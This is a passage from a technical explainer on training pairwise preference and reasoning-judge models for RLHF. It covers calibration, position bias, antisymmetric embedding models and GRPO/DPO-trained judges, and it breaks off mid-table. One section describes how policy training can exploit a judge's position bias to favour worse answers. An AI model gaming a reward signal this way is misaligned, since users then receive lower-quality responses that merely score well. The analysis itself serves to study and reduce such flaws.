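With more epochs, the model can start to memorise training labels. Once it predicts a label correctly, it can always reduce the training loss by becoming more confident. Suppose a model picks the right winner in 80% of validation pairs. If it gives each response it picks a probability of 0.8, its average loss is 0.50. If that probability rises to 0.98 (log-odds of 4), the loss rises to 0.82, but accuracy stays at 80%. Stopping when accuracy levels off, as Tang and colleagues did, can therefore leave a model that chooses well but is overconfident.

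To test memorisation, Zhang, Zhou and Cai replaced the training labels in HH-RLHF with random ones and trained two kinds of model from the same 1.4-billion-parameter base for three epochs. The first was a reward model, whose training loss stayed near that of random guessing. The second was a policy that they trained directly on the comparisons, scoring each response by the probabilities the policy assigned to its tokens. The policy's training loss fell almost to zero, and its loss on the real validation labels rose.

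They attribute the difference to the output layer, which has about 2,000 weights in the reward model and 103 million in the policy. A pairwise model with two label tokens also relies on only a few thousand output weights, but it can use details of both responses to tell training pairs apart. The test did not include a pairwise model, so it is unclear how readily one memorises. A developer can find out by repeating the test on one with random labels. If the training loss still falls well below 0.693, the model is memorising.

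A model can also overfit to superficial features. Nie and colleagues filter out pairs based on differences in length and emoji count, so that their models don't learn to rely on these features. Accuracy on an ordinary validation set doesn't reveal this problem, because the same correlations help the model there too. One way to detect it is to measure accuracy separately on validation pairs in which the shorter response won.

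The choice of checkpoint can also overfit to the data used to compare checkpoints. Munos and colleagues report the peak accuracy on their test curves, so the same data was used to select the checkpoint and to measure its quality. This probably makes their figures slightly too high for both the pairwise model and the reward model.

### Calibration on held-out comparisons

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur. Among comparisons where the model gives the first response a probability of about 0.7, annotators should choose it about 70% of the time.

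To check this, a developer takes comparisons that played no part in training and looks at the probability the model gives to its own predicted winner. The developer then groups the comparisons by this probability and calculates how often the predictions in each group were right. Here is an invented result for 1,000 comparisons:

| Comparisons | Average probability for the predicted winner | Share of correct predictions |
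|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.55 | 0.54 |
| 300 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| 300 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

The expected calibration error is the average gap between the last two columns, weighted by the number of comparisons:

0.4 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.15 = 0.076.

This model is well calibrated on close calls and overconfident on the rest.

Small validation sets make the check unreliable. HelpSteer2-Preference has 352 validation pairs, so ten equal groups would contain about 35 pairs each, and chance alone would typically move the share in a group by seven or eight percentage points. Using fewer groups gives steadier shares but can hide errors that cancel within a group.

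The held-out labels also need to come from the population the model should represent. If the developer kept only pairs on which annotators agreed, a model that had learned the true preference probabilities would look underconfident. A low calibration error doesn't make a model useful, because a model that always returns 0.5 is perfectly calibrated when the responses are in random order. The developer should therefore check the loss as well.

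Published calibration figures for pairwise models are scarce. Zhang, Zhou and Cai measured the calibration of two judges that answer A or B, both built on Gemma 2B, a small Google model. Another language model produced the reference labels. The calibration error was 0.46 for the judge they only prompted and 0.32 for the one they trained to compare responses. A reward model had an error of 0.24. However, the test doesn't isolate the effect of reading both responses together, because the judges used a base model chosen for its ability to follow instructions.

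The trained judge was right 68.3% of the time. If its error of 0.32 is the gap between its confidence and its accuracy, that is about the error it would have if it were nearly certain of every answer. Training on comparisons evidently doesn't guarantee usable probabilities.

A common correction is temperature scaling, which divides all log-odds by one number T:

P(y1 ≻ y2 | x) = σ(s / T).

The developer chooses the T that gives the lowest loss on the validation set. For the earlier model with log-odds of 4 and an accuracy of 80%, the best T is 2.9, which lowers its probability for the predicted winner from 0.98 to 0.80. Because T is positive, the sign of the log-odds and the predicted winner stay the same. Halving PairRanker's score difference to get log-odds is the same operation with T = 2.

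Temperature scaling can't correct a constant preference for the first position, because it divides the log-odds and the correction requires adding to them. It also applies only to responses like those in the validation set. Tang and colleagues found that their 770-million-parameter model became less accurate as the policy moved away from the responses in the original data. A developer who uses the probabilities during policy training should therefore repeat the check on newly labelled responses from the current policy.

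## Making the prediction independent of response order

Suppose a pairwise model reads poem A first and poem B second, and gives A a 0.60 probability of being preferred. The developer then swaps the poems, and the model gives B a probability of 0.55. The two predictions contradict each other, because the model favors whichever poem comes first. An antisymmetric model would have given B a probability of 0.40 after the swap. Only the order has changed, so the gap between 0.40 and 0.55 comes from position bias.

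### Why shuffled training leaves some bias

Attention weights depend on the contents of the vectors. Without information about position, a bidirectional transformer would treat its input as an unordered collection of tokens and could not distinguish "the cat watched the goldfish" from "the goldfish watched the cat". Position encoding adds information about each token's place to the vectors or to the attention weights. As a result, the same poem produces different vectors when it is the first response than when it is the second.

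In a decoder, causal attention creates another difference between the two positions, because only the second response's tokens can attend to the other response. The model uses the same weights for both orders, but its architecture doesn't guarantee that the two predictions will agree.

Shuffling the order of the two responses in each training pair penalizes the network for predictions that depend on order, but the penalty is weak when the bias is small. If annotators split evenly on a pair, a model that always gives the first response a probability of 0.55 has an average loss of 0.698, while the lowest possible loss is 0.693. The extra loss grows roughly with the square of the bias, so removing a small remaining bias hardly improves the loss.

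The network may also start out biased. Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) report in *A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* that starting from pretrained weights often introduces a significant position bias, such as a preference for whichever response comes first.

### Measuring the bias

Let s(A, B) be the model's log-odds for the first response when A comes first, and s(B, A) its log-odds for the first response when B comes first. Define

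d = [s(A, B) − s(B, A)] / 2 and h = [s(A, B) + s(B, A)] / 2.

Then s(A, B) = d + h and s(B, A) = −d + h. Swapping the responses flips the sign of d but leaves h unchanged, so d is the model's preference between the two texts and h is its position bias.

In the example, the log-odds of preferring the first response are 0.41 when A is first and 0.20 when B is first. This gives d = 0.10 and h = 0.30, so the bias towards the first position is three times as large as the preference for A.

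The verdict changes with the order exactly when h is larger in magnitude than d, so the share of changed verdicts depends on the test pairs as well as on the model. If h is 0.3 for every pair and d follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation 1, the verdict changes for 24% of pairs. If the standard deviation is 3, as in a test set where many pairs contain one clearly worse response, the verdict changes for only 8%, although the bias is the same. Developers should therefore report the average and spread of h alongside the share of changed verdicts.

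A quick check for position bias is to put the same response in both positions. The preference part d must then be zero, so any departure of the predicted probability from 0.5 is position bias. This check can miss a bias that appears only when the responses differ, such as when one is much longer.

Published measurements for trained pairwise models are thin. Zhang and colleagues describe the output of such models as "still highly asymmetric" after shuffling, but they give no figure with the remark. Tang and colleagues likewise report that some bias remained in their models without saying how much. Xu and colleagues at ByteDance don't give a rate of changed verdicts either, but they do give their model's accuracy in each order and its accuracy after averaging the two. These figures set limits on the rate:

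| Test set | Accuracy, one order | Accuracy, other order | Accuracy, both averaged | Changed verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-house Chinese data, similar to the training data | 68.3% | 68.4% | 69.5% | 2% to 63% |
| Prompts unlike the training data | 74.4% | 70.5% | 74.4% | 4% to 55% |
| RewardBench | 89.5% | 90.2% | 91.0% | 2% to 20% |

The last column is calculated from the error rates in the two orders. When a verdict changes with the order, the model is right in one order and wrong in the other, so the rate of changed verdicts cannot exceed the sum of the two error rates. For RewardBench, that sum is 10.5% + 9.8%, or about 20%.

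Averaging the predictions from the two orders can improve accuracy only on pairs where the orders disagree. A single order is right on half of those pairs, on average, so averaging can raise accuracy by at most half the percentage of pairs on which they disagree. On RewardBench, averaging gained 1.15 points over the two orders' mean accuracy, so the verdict must have changed with the order on at least 2.3% of pairs.

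The true rates could lie anywhere in these wide ranges. Accuracy is also a poor test for position bias, as the first row shows. The model is almost equally accurate in both orders, but its predictions must disagree on some pairs, because averaging them improved the result. This model had extra training to reduce such disagreement, so a model trained with shuffling alone may well be less consistent.

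### Running both orders

The simplest remedy is to run the model twice and combine the answers. In the example, A gets 0.60 in one order and 1 − 0.55 = 0.45 in the other, which average to 0.525. In general, with q(A, B) for the probability that the model gives to the first response when A comes first,

P(A ≻ B) = ½ [q(A, B) + 1 − q(B, A)].

Swapping A and B in this formula gives one minus the original value, so the combined prediction is antisymmetric no matter how biased the model is. Every comparison requires a second pass through the model.

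A developer can instead average the log-odds, which removes h and gives a probability of σ(d), or 0.526 in the example. The two methods always predict the same winner, because each gives A a probability above 0.5 exactly when q(A, B) is greater than q(B, A), but their probabilities can differ. Suppose the true log-odds for A are 2, a probability of 0.88, and the model adds 1 to the log-odds of whichever response comes first. A's probability is then 0.95 when it comes first and 0.73 when it comes second. Averaging the log-odds recovers 0.88, while averaging the probabilities gives 0.84.

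Averaging log-odds therefore seems preferable when the bias acts like a constant added to the log-odds. Xu and colleagues average the probabilities. Their model answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether one response is better than the other, and they note that averaging also cancels any general tendency to answer "yes". They add that averaging works like combining two models, since errors that occur in only one order partly cancel. With either method, the developer should check the calibration of the combined prediction, because that is the one being used.

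The developer doesn't always need to run the model on both orders of every pair. If h is nearly the same for all pairs, the developer can measure its average on validation data and subtract it from the log-odds. This leaves any bias that varies from pair to pair. If the developer only wants one policy's average win rate over thousands of prompts, a random order for each prompt is enough, because on average it gives the same result as running both orders. Randomizing the order doesn't make individual predictions more reliable.

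A combined probability near one half can mean that the model scored the responses about equally in both orders, or that it strongly favoured the first position each time. If it gives whichever response comes first a probability of 0.95, each response's average over the two orders is exactly 0.5, but that average provides almost no information about the texts. A developer who keeps both outputs can spot these pairs and send them to a person.

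### How policy training can exploit the bias

Position bias matters more when a policy learns from the predictions, because training reinforces whatever raises the reward. Tang and colleagues found that reinforcement learning could easily exploit the remaining bias if they used only one order to decide the winner, which could lead to unintended behaviour. They don't describe the behaviour or report how large the effect was.

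If the policy's response always comes first and the position bias h is the same for every text, h adds the same amount to the log-odds of every response the policy could write, so it doesn't favor one over another. A bias that varies with the text is dangerous because training can shift the policy toward responses with a larger h.

For example, suppose the policy can write answer A or answer B, and the model compares each with the same opponent. A is as good as the opponent (d = 0) and has a small bias towards the first position (h = 0.1). B is slightly worse than the opponent (d = −0.2), but some feature of it produces a large bias towards the first position (h = 0.8). When the policy's answer is placed first, the model gives A a σ(0.1) = 0.52 probability of being preferred and B a σ(0.6) = 0.65 probability, so training moves the policy towards B, the worse answer. With the bias removed,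 the probabilities are 0.50 and 0.45, and training moves the policy towards A.

Tang and colleagues' training differed from this example because both responses came from the policy. If the order of the responses was random, a feature that helps a response when it comes first should hurt it equally when it comes second. This should make the labels noisier rather than consistently push training in the wrong direction. The exploitation they saw may therefore have depended on training details they don't describe.

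They ran both orders during training and evaluation, and preferred the response with the higher probability of winning when shown first. In the example with the poems, A wins because 0.60 is greater than 0.55. Averaging would choose the same winner, but this rule discards the size of the preference, so a policy trained on it gets the same signal from a near-tie as from a clear win.

### Penalising disagreement during training

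A developer can also train the model to be more consistent in the first place. Xu and colleagues put both orders of every comparison in the same training batch and add a penalty to the cross-entropy loss:

loss = cross-entropy + 0.1 × (P₁ − P₂)²,

where P₁ and P₂ are the probabilities that the model gives to the same response in the two orders. They trained on 261,760 human comparisons.

If the model gives poem A probabilities of 0.60 and 0.45 in the two orders, the squared difference is 0.0225 and the penalty is 0.002. If annotators preferred A, the average cross-entropy over the two orders is 0.65, about 300 times the penalty. It is fairer to compare the penalty with only the part of the cross-entropy that comes from the bias. For an evenly split pair with a small bias h, the bias raises the average cross-entropy by about h²/8, and the penalty adds about h²/40. The penalty therefore strengthens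 the incentive to remove the bias by about a fifth on such pairs.

Xu and colleagues chose a small weight to preserve some difference between the positions. A much larger weight could cause problems, because a model that returns 0.5 for everything incurs no penalty. The penalty also shrinks as the model becomes more confident. With h = 0.3, the gap between P₁ and P₂ is 0.15 if d is 0, but only 0.03 if d is 3. A heavy penalty might therefore push the model towards overconfidence as well as consistency.

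The penalty did not eliminate the bias. On prompts unlike the training data, accuracy still differed by almost four points between the two orders, and Xu and colleagues averaged the model's predictions over both orders when using it. They compared the model with a reward model but not with a pairwise model trained without the penalty, so their results don't show how much the penalty helped.

### Subtracting two joint scores

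Another design makes the model antisymmetric by construction while still reading both responses together. Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, use a template with the prompt, the first response and the second response, followed by a question. A language model with a new output head reads the text and returns one number, S. They run both orders and define the log-odds as

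s(A, B) = S(A, B) − S(B, A).

Exchanging A and B flips the sign of the log-odds, whatever the network has learned. If both responses are the same, the two scores are equal and the probability is exactly 0.5. Suppose S is 1.4 when A comes first and 1.0 when B comes first. The log-odds for A are then 1.4 − 1.0 = 0.4, and the probability that A is preferred is 0.60.

At prediction time, this is much like averaging the log-odds over both orders, apart from a factor of two. But a developer who averages only after training has trained the model to be right in each order separately. Kumar and colleagues apply the loss to the difference itself, so training optimises the same quantity that they later use for prediction.

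The loss is −log σ(S(c) − S(r)), where S is the model's score for a text, c is the text with the preferred response first, and r is the text with the rejected response first. A constant added to S cancels in the subtraction, so always favouring the first position does not reduce the loss.

For the same reason, S has no meaning by itself. Adding 5 to both scores changes neither the prediction nor the loss, so a developer cannot run only one order and read S as a preference. PairRanker also subtracts one score from another, but it gets both scores from a single pass over one order, so its subtraction doesn't guarantee antisymmetry.

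The format doesn't restrict which preferences the model can represent. For any antisymmetric set of log-odds, including one that contains cycles, setting S(A, B) to half the log-odds of A over B makes S(A, B) − S(B, A) equal the full log-odds. The format also doesn't seem to prevent good accuracy. On legal-advice comparisons from SHP, a model built this way on Llama 2 13B matched 81.9% of labels, close to the best earlier result of about 81%. But Kumar and colleagues didn't train the same network in the ordinary single-order format, so the subtraction's effect on accuracy is unknown.

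Antisymmetry removes only the bias that comes from position. Kumar and colleagues tested a model based on Llama 2 7B whose predictions were perfectly consistent across orders. They gave it two copies of the same answer and put the irrelevant sentence "I am a woman." at the start of one. The model preferred the copy with the added sentence about 99% of the time. When they added the sentence only to the worse answer in each pair, accuracy fell by 18 percentage points.

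### Embedding each response separately

The remedies above all process the responses jointly. Zhang and colleagues' General Preference embedding Model (GPM) instead processes each response separately with the prompt, as a reward model does, but outputs a vector, called the response's embedding, rather than a single number. A fixed antisymmetric formula then compares the two embeddings.

In the smallest version, each embedding has two numbers. If the first response has the vector (v₁, v₂) and the second has (w₁, w₂), the log-odds for the first are

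s = v₁w₂ − v₂w₁.

Swapping the vectors flips the sign, and comparing a vector with itself gives zero. Zhang and colleagues write the formula with an operator, a matrix that rotates the first vector by 90 degrees, from (v₁, v₂) to (−v₂, v₁), and then take the dot product with the second vector. Larger embeddings have 2k numbers, which form k pairs. The operator rotates each pair separately, and the log-odds are the sum of the k dot products.

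The formula also has a geometric form. In one plane, s equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the sine of the angle from the first vector to the second, measured anticlockwise. The first response is the favourite if the second lies less than half a turn anticlockwise from it. (The paper's definition and its theorem use opposite signs, which only reverses the direction.)

Bradley-Terry is a special case in which each response has the vector (r, 1), where r is its score. For the goldfish poems with scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the formula gives 1.2 × 1 − 1 × 0.2 = 1, and σ(1) = 0.73, as before. Replacing the 1 in each vector with another positive constant c multiplies every score difference by c.

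The network that Zhang and colleagues train is slightly more restricted. It scales every embedding to length 1, which keeps training stable, and then multiplies each plane's contribution by a weight that it computes from the prompt. Two vectors of the form (r, 1) with different scores r can't both have length 1, so a two-dimensional version can only approximate Bradley-Terry. With four dimensions, the extra plane can make up the remaining length without affecting the comparison, so the network can match Bradley-Terry exactly for scores within a limited range.

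### How many dimensions the embeddings need

Zhang and colleagues prove that for any k responses and any antisymmetric set of log-odds between them, some embeddings with 2k dimensions reproduce every value. The proof constructs these embeddings by giving each response a vector made of two lists of k numbers. The first list identifies the response, with a 1 in its own place and 0 elsewhere. The second holds half of its log-odds against each of the k responses. To compare A with B, the formula takes the value for B in A's second list and subtracts the value for A in B's second list. These two values are equal in size and opposite in sign, so the subtraction gives the full log-odds.

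A second theorem in the paper shows that k dimensions are enough when k is even. More generally, the number needed equals the rank of the table of log-odds, and the rank of an antisymmetric table is always even. For three responses, the rank is therefore at most two, so two dimensions can represent any log-odds.

In the earlier case, A beats B and B beats C, each with log-odds of 1, but A beats C with log-odds of only 0.41. No three scores fit these numbers, but the vectors (1, 0) for A, (0, 1) for B and (−1, 0.41) for C reproduce them exactly.

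Two dimensions are also enough for a cycle. Place three vectors in a plane, 120° apart, each with a squared length of 0.80. The log-odds for each response against the next one anticlockwise are

0.80 × sin 120° = 0.80 × 0.866 = 0.693,

and σ(0.693) = 2/3. The first response beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 2/3. These are the probabilities in the earlier example with three groups of annotators, where the best Bradley-Terry fit could only predict 0.5.

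Huang and colleagues write in their background section that GPM can represent cycles when it has more than two dimensions. The calculation shows that two dimensions are enough, and elsewhere in the paper they state that GPM can model cycles at any size, including two dimensions.

Their theorem is narrower, and it is correct. A single plane cannot represent a cycle together with another response that beats every member of it, such as three flawed poems that beat each other in a circle and a fourth that everyone prefers. For the fourth poem to beat the other three, their vectors must all lie within half a turn anticlockwise of its vector. But vectors within the same half turn can be ranked by angle, so they can't form a cycle.

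Adding a second plane solves the problem. The first plane still holds the cycle among the three poems, and the fourth poem has the vector (0, 0) there. In the second plane, each of the three has the vector (0, 1) and the fourth has (2.2, 1). The second plane adds nothing to the log-odds between any two of the three, and the fourth is preferred to each of them with log-odds of 2.2, a probability of 0.90.

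The theorem also states that for any fixed number of dimensions, some cycle cannot be represented together with such a winner. This can only be true of cycles with further constraints on the preferences between their members, because a simple cycle of any length fits in one plane, with its members evenly spaced around a circle, and the second plane can then represent the winner.

### Tests on cyclic data

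Zhang and colleagues trained GPM and a Bradley-Terry reward model, both starting from Gemma 2B, on each of the four cyclic datasets they built from UltraFeedback. GPM predicted 100% of the test preferences correctly on all four datasets, while the reward model predicted 62.4%, 61.6%, 50.0% and 62.9% correctly.

The paper describes the reward model as guessing at random, but this fits only the third dataset. A ranking can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right, so its limit is 67% when all three pairs are equally common. The reward model came fairly close to that limit on the other datasets, so the formula limited its accuracy more than poor training did.

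GPM's perfect score shows that a trained network can learn embeddings that form a cycle, not just that suitable vectors exist. The score is weaker evidence that the network generalises, because the test pairs came from the same dataset as the training pairs. The results table also includes no model that reads both responses together, so it doesn't show whether GPM learns cycles better than an ordinary pairwise model.

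Huang and colleagues tested the harder case, in which three of the four responses to each UltraFeedback prompt form a cycle and the fourth beats them all. Accuracy rose in two stages, from about 50% to 75% and then towards 100%. A model that has learned only to pick the winner would score 75%, because it gets the three pairs that include the winner right and guesses on the other three. GPM with two dimensions failed to learn the cycle, as the theorem predicts.

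### Separating the ranking from the cycles

The model that did best in that test adds a score to the embeddings. Huang and colleagues call it the Hybrid Reward-Cyclic model (HRC), and its log-odds are

s = [r(y1) − r(y2)] + c(y1, y2),

where r is a score as in Bradley-Terry and c compares two embeddings as in GPM. One language model computes both parts, using separate output heads, and reads each response separately. HRC reached 75% accuracy sooner than a four-dimensional GPM and had a higher final accuracy, even when its own embeddings had only two dimensions.

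A large enough GPM can represent anything HRC can, because one extra plane with the vector (r, 1) can replace the score. HRC's advantage is that the ranking is built in, while GPM has to learn to use one of its planes this way. If most human preferences follow a ranking with a few cycles, building in the ranking is a sensible starting point.

The two parts are meant to match the split of log-odds into a transitive part and a cyclic part. For c to be purely cyclic, each response's average c against all the others must be zero, which is guaranteed if the embeddings average to zero. In one trained HRC model, Huang and colleagues found an average embedding of about (0.13, −0.51), whose length of 0.53 is large given that every embedding has length 1. They acknowledge that the part meant to be cyclic therefore contained some of the ranking.

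The developer can correct this after training without changing any prediction. They subtract the average embedding, m, from every embedding and add to each response's score the result of comparing its original embedding with m. The new embeddings average to zero, and the scores now contain the whole ranking. Without this step, c could be large even if the data contained no cycles, so its size would be a poor measure of how cyclic the preferences are.

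### What separate embeddings give up

Computing one embedding per response also requires fewer passes when there are many candidates. But GPM and HRC lose the main feature of the ordinary pairwise model, which is that each response can affect how the network processes the other. In the example of the two goldfish-feeding answers, the network embeds each answer without information about the other, so each embedding has to record the feeding time and every other detail that might matter in some comparison.

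Xu and colleagues had a related problem when they trained a single-score model to imitate their pairwise model. They needed its scores for part of their policy training, and the resulting policy was worse on five of six kinds of task. They attribute this to errors in the imitation, since the single-score model could not compare the two responses directly. The evidence is indirect, and an embedding can hold more information than a single score, but the network that produces the embedding also cannot read the two responses together.

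The expressiveness theorem doesn't remove this restriction. Its construction starts from a finite table of known log-odds and stores each response's log-odds against all the others in that response's embedding. A network that reads one response has no such table, so it has to predict from the text how that response would compare with others that may not have been written yet.

The number of dimensions may also have to grow with the number of responses. Two dimensions are enough for any number of responses if the preferences follow Bradley-Terry, but if each pair's log-odds are unrelated to the others', a hundred responses generally need a hundred dimensions. Zhang and colleagues tried between two and eight dimensions on ordinary preference data. A network of fixed size can represent any preferences among a few responses, but it can only approximate irregular preferences among the many responses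 a policy can write.

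## Models that write reasoning before choosing

A direct-choice model reads the prompt and both responses and immediately outputs its label token. A language model can instead write an analysis of the two responses before choosing. Each token it writes becomes part of its input, so it can work in steps. Given a maths problem, for example, it can solve the problem and check both answers against its solution.

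Developers had already prompted chat models to explain their judgments before choosing. In *Generative Reward Models*, Mahan, Phung and colleagues (2024) trained a model to do this using ordinary preference data. In one of their examples, a user asks for two animal species that live in the ocean. Response A is "Dolphin and shark", and response B names sharks, whales and dolphins. Before this training, the model wrote approvingly of B's detail and chose B. After training, it wrote that the user had asked for two species and B named three, and it chose A.

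Researchers call such models generative reward models or reasoning judges. Both names also cover models that analyse and score one response at a time.

### Labels without reasons

A comparison records which response the annotator chose, but usually not why. In the ocean example, the label A is equally consistent with an analysis that counts the species and one that praises A's brevity or its mention of dolphins. Ordinary maximum-likelihood training needs a target for every token the model writes, but the data provide one only for the last token, which states the choice.

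Developers get round this by letting the model write its own analyses. The label then decides which of them training should make more likely.

### Keeping analyses that end in the right choice

Mahan and colleagues started from the Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), a 2022 method for teaching language models to reason. Their version works in rounds:

1. The model reads each comparison, writes an analysis and ends with A or B.
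2. The developer discards every analysis whose verdict differs from the label.
3. The developer fine-tunes the model on the remaining analyses and verdicts with the usual next-token loss.
4. The updated model writes analyses for a new part of the dataset, and the process repeats.

With z for the analysis, the loss on one kept example is

−log P(z | x, y1, y2) − log P(label | x, y1, y2, z).

The first term trains the model to write that analysis and the second to draw the right verdict from it.

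This training brought almost no improvement when Mahan and colleagues tried it on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with UltraFeedback's GPT-4 labels. After three rounds, the model matched 67.4% of held-out labels, compared with 67.8% for the untrained model when prompted for an analysis.

One likely reason is that a bad analysis of a two-way choice still picks the right response half the time. Suppose 40 of every 100 analyses find the real difference between the responses and the other 60 end in a guess. The filter keeps the 40 good analyses and about 30 lucky guesses, so about 43% of the training examples contain bad reasoning. Maths problems with numerical answers are less prone to this problem, because bad reasoning rarely produces the right number.

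The filter also removes the pairs that the model finds hardest. STaR addresses this by showing the model the label and asking for an analysis that justifies it. When Mahan and colleagues trained on such justifications, accuracy on UltraFeedback rose to 73.2%. But accuracy on RewardBench, which contains other kinds of prompts, fell from 75.8% after the first round to 69.5% after the third. They suspect that analyses written by a model that has seen the label differ too much from those it writes on its own. Training on GPT-4's analyses caused a similar problem. A model trained only on them reached 62.6% on UltraFeedback, lower than the untrained model.

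Filtering is still used as a first stage. *JudgePanel* (2026) starts from 20,000 human-labelled comparisons from Chatbot Arena and keeps 8,500 written deliberations with correct verdicts for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

### Learning from wrong analyses as well

The discarded analyses also contain information. Mahan and colleagues paired analyses that ended in the right choice with analyses of the same comparison that ended in the wrong one, and trained with Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). This method applies the Bradley-Terry loss to a language model's own probabilities. Let g be an analysis and verdict that agree with the label, and b one that disagrees. The loss is

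−log σ(β [log(π(g) / π₀(g)) − log(π(b) / π₀(b))]),

where π is the model's current probability of writing the text, π₀ is its probability before training, and β sets how strongly the loss reacts to changes.

At the start of training, π equals π₀, so the loss is log 2 = 0.69. If training doubles the probability of g and halves that of b, the expression in square brackets becomes log 4. With β = 1, the value Mahan and colleagues used, the loss falls to −log 0.8 = 0.22.

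Lucky guesses matter less here because guesses end up on both sides in similar numbers, so their effects partly cancel. Accuracy rose to 73.6% on UltraFeedback. On UltraInteract, a set of maths, code and logic problems, it was 90.2%, compared with 80.1% for fine-tuning on the right analyses alone.

*JURIST* (2026) applies the same idea to a model that judges computer code, and counts an answer in the wrong format as a wrong choice. It also trains a version by reinforcement learning, the method used to train most of the recent reasoning judges.

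### Reinforcement learning on the verdict

Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *J1*, trained judges of 8 billion and 70 billion parameters from Llama models at Meta. For each comparison, the model writes five analyses with verdicts. A verdict that matches the label earns a reward of 1, and any other verdict earns 0. The algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the others in its group:

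advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

If three of the five verdicts are right, the mean reward is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.49. Each right answer gets an advantage of 0.82 and each wrong one gets −1.22. Training raises the probability of every token in the right answers and lowers it for those in the wrong ones, but limits how far one update can go. If all five verdicts are right or all five are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the comparison.

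Whitehouse and colleagues put both orders of each pair in the same batch. They also tried rewarding the model only when it is right in both orders. The table gives results for the 8-billion-parameter model on pairs where one response is objectively correct.

| Training | Right in both orders | Verdict changes with order |
|---|---|---|
| One random order per pair | 38.3% | 36.7% |
| Both orders, separate rewards | 39.1% | 36.8% |
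| Both orders, reward only if both are right | 43.9% | 28.7% |

Showing the model both orders of the two responses did not make its verdicts more consistent on this test until the reward depended on consistency. The larger model, trained with a separate reward for each order, still changed its verdict on 21.9% of the pairs when the order was reversed.

J1's training set contains no human comparisons. For 17,000 chat prompts, a language model altered the instruction and answered the altered version, and this answer became the rejected response to the original prompt. For 5,000 maths problems, the rejected response had a wrong final answer. Whitehouse and colleagues could therefore be fairly sure of the labels, but J1 learned to spot the faults these methods produced, which may differ from the faults people care about.

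An earlier judge, EvalPlanner, used the same data as J1 but trained with DPO, so comparing the two is a reasonable way to compare the training methods. On the Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE) benchmark, J1 scored 69.6% and EvalPlanner 67.9% at 70 billion parameters. At 8 billion, J1 scored 59.8% and EvalPlanner 54.1%.

Later methods often fine-tune the judge on selected analyses before reinforcement learning. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) fine-tunes on analyses from a stronger model, then applies GRPO using labels from another language model. *ReasonGRM* (2025) selects analyses by how likely the model is to generate them, then uses reinforcement learning on difficult examples. It reports an average gain of 1.8% over earlier generative reward models.

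A reward for the verdict gives every token in an answer the same credit, including tokens in a useless paragraph that precedes a correct verdict. *Training LLM Judges from Language Feedback via Position-Selective Self-Distillation* (2026) criticises this, and adds that such a reward makes no use of annotators' written reasons even when a dataset has them.

### The analysis as a hidden variable

A model that samples an analysis before choosing no longer has one probability for a label that a developer can read off in a single pass. Different analyses can lead it to different choices. The probability of the label is an average over all the analyses it might write:

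P(label | x, y1, y2) = Σ_z P(z | x, y1, y2) × P(label | x, y1, y2, z).

The data never contain z, so it is a latent, or hidden, variable. Maximum likelihood requires the log of this average, which differs from the average of the logs.

Suppose the model writes one of two analyses with equal probability. It gives the correct label a probability of 0.9 after the first and 0.3 after the second. The average probability is 0.6, so the true loss is −log 0.6 = 0.51. Averaging the losses for the two analyses instead gives (0.11 + 1.20) / 2 = 0.65.

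For a judge that reads both responses together, the average of the losses is never below the true loss, so a developer can minimise the average as an upper bound. However, the average gives both analyses equal weight. The gradient of the true loss weights each analysis by its share of the label's probability, here 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second, so training shifts the model towards the analysis that gives the label a higher probability.

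Feng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Bradley-Terry Policy Optimization for Generative Preference Modeling*, study a harder case. Their model analyses each response separately and then answers "Yes" or "No" to a question such as whether the response is good. With p₊ and p₋ for the average probabilities of "Yes" for the preferred and the rejected response, the preference probability is

p₊ / (p₊ + p₋).

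This is a ratio of averages, so the average loss over analyses is no longer an upper bound on the true loss. If p₊ is 0.6 and p₋ is 0.4, the true loss is 0.51. If the analyses of the preferred response give 0.9 or 0.3 equally often and those of the rejected response always give 0.4, the average loss is 0.61. If the preferred response always gets 0.6 and the rejected one gets 0.1 or 0.7 equally often, the average loss is 0.46. A developer who minimised this average could lower it without improving the true loss.

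Feng and colleagues instead estimate the gradient of the true loss from four sampled analyses per response. The estimate multiplies each comparison's update by the probability the model currently assigns to the wrong outcome, as in ordinary Bradley-Terry training. In a test with Llama 3.2 3B, removing this factor cut accuracy from 70.5% to 59.1% on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and from 81.6% to 62.1% on maths.

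The same issue affects a joint judge trained with a reward of 1 for the right verdict. Its expected reward is P, the probability it assigns to the labeled verdict. Maximum likelihood uses log P instead, whose gradient is 1/P times as large, so it multiplies the update by 10 when P is 0.1 and by only 1.1 when P is 0.9. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which multiplies the update by about 3.3 in both cases, so badly predicted comparisons get no more extra weight than well-predicted ones.

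### Recovering a preference probability

A developer who needs a probability can sample several analyses and count the verdicts. If 19 of 32 favour the first response, the estimate is 0.59. Xu and colleagues describe this kind of voting as a way to estimate the model's average preference when individual analyses vary randomly.

The alternative is to average the probability of the label token after each analysis. In the example with 0.9 and 0.3, a single analysis gives one of these two numbers, and the average over many is about 0.6. With 32 analyses, the typical sampling error is 0.05 for averaging probabilities and 0.09 for counting votes. This advantage disappears if every analysis ends with an explicit conclusion, because the label token's probability is then near 0 or 1.

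Both methods estimate how often the model would choose each response, which can differ from how often people would. Like the absolute-error loss, a reward for matching the label trains the model to always choose the response most annotators prefer. Repeated filtering has a similar effect. Suppose two thirds of annotators prefer the first response and the model starts by choosing it half the time. If the model fits the kept verdicts perfectly, it chooses that response 67% of the time after one round, 80% after two and 89% after three. Vote shares from a trained judge therefore need calibration on held-out human comparisons.

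Some judges also output the strength of their preference. One version of *Think-RM* (2025) ends its output with a number from −3 to 3. Like annotators' ratings, this number measures strength, not probability.

### Gains over direct choice

Mahan and colleagues trained a direct-choice model on the same base model and UltraFeedback comparisons as their reasoning model. The results for the trained reasoning model come from the third round of DPO.

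| Model | UltraFeedback | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|
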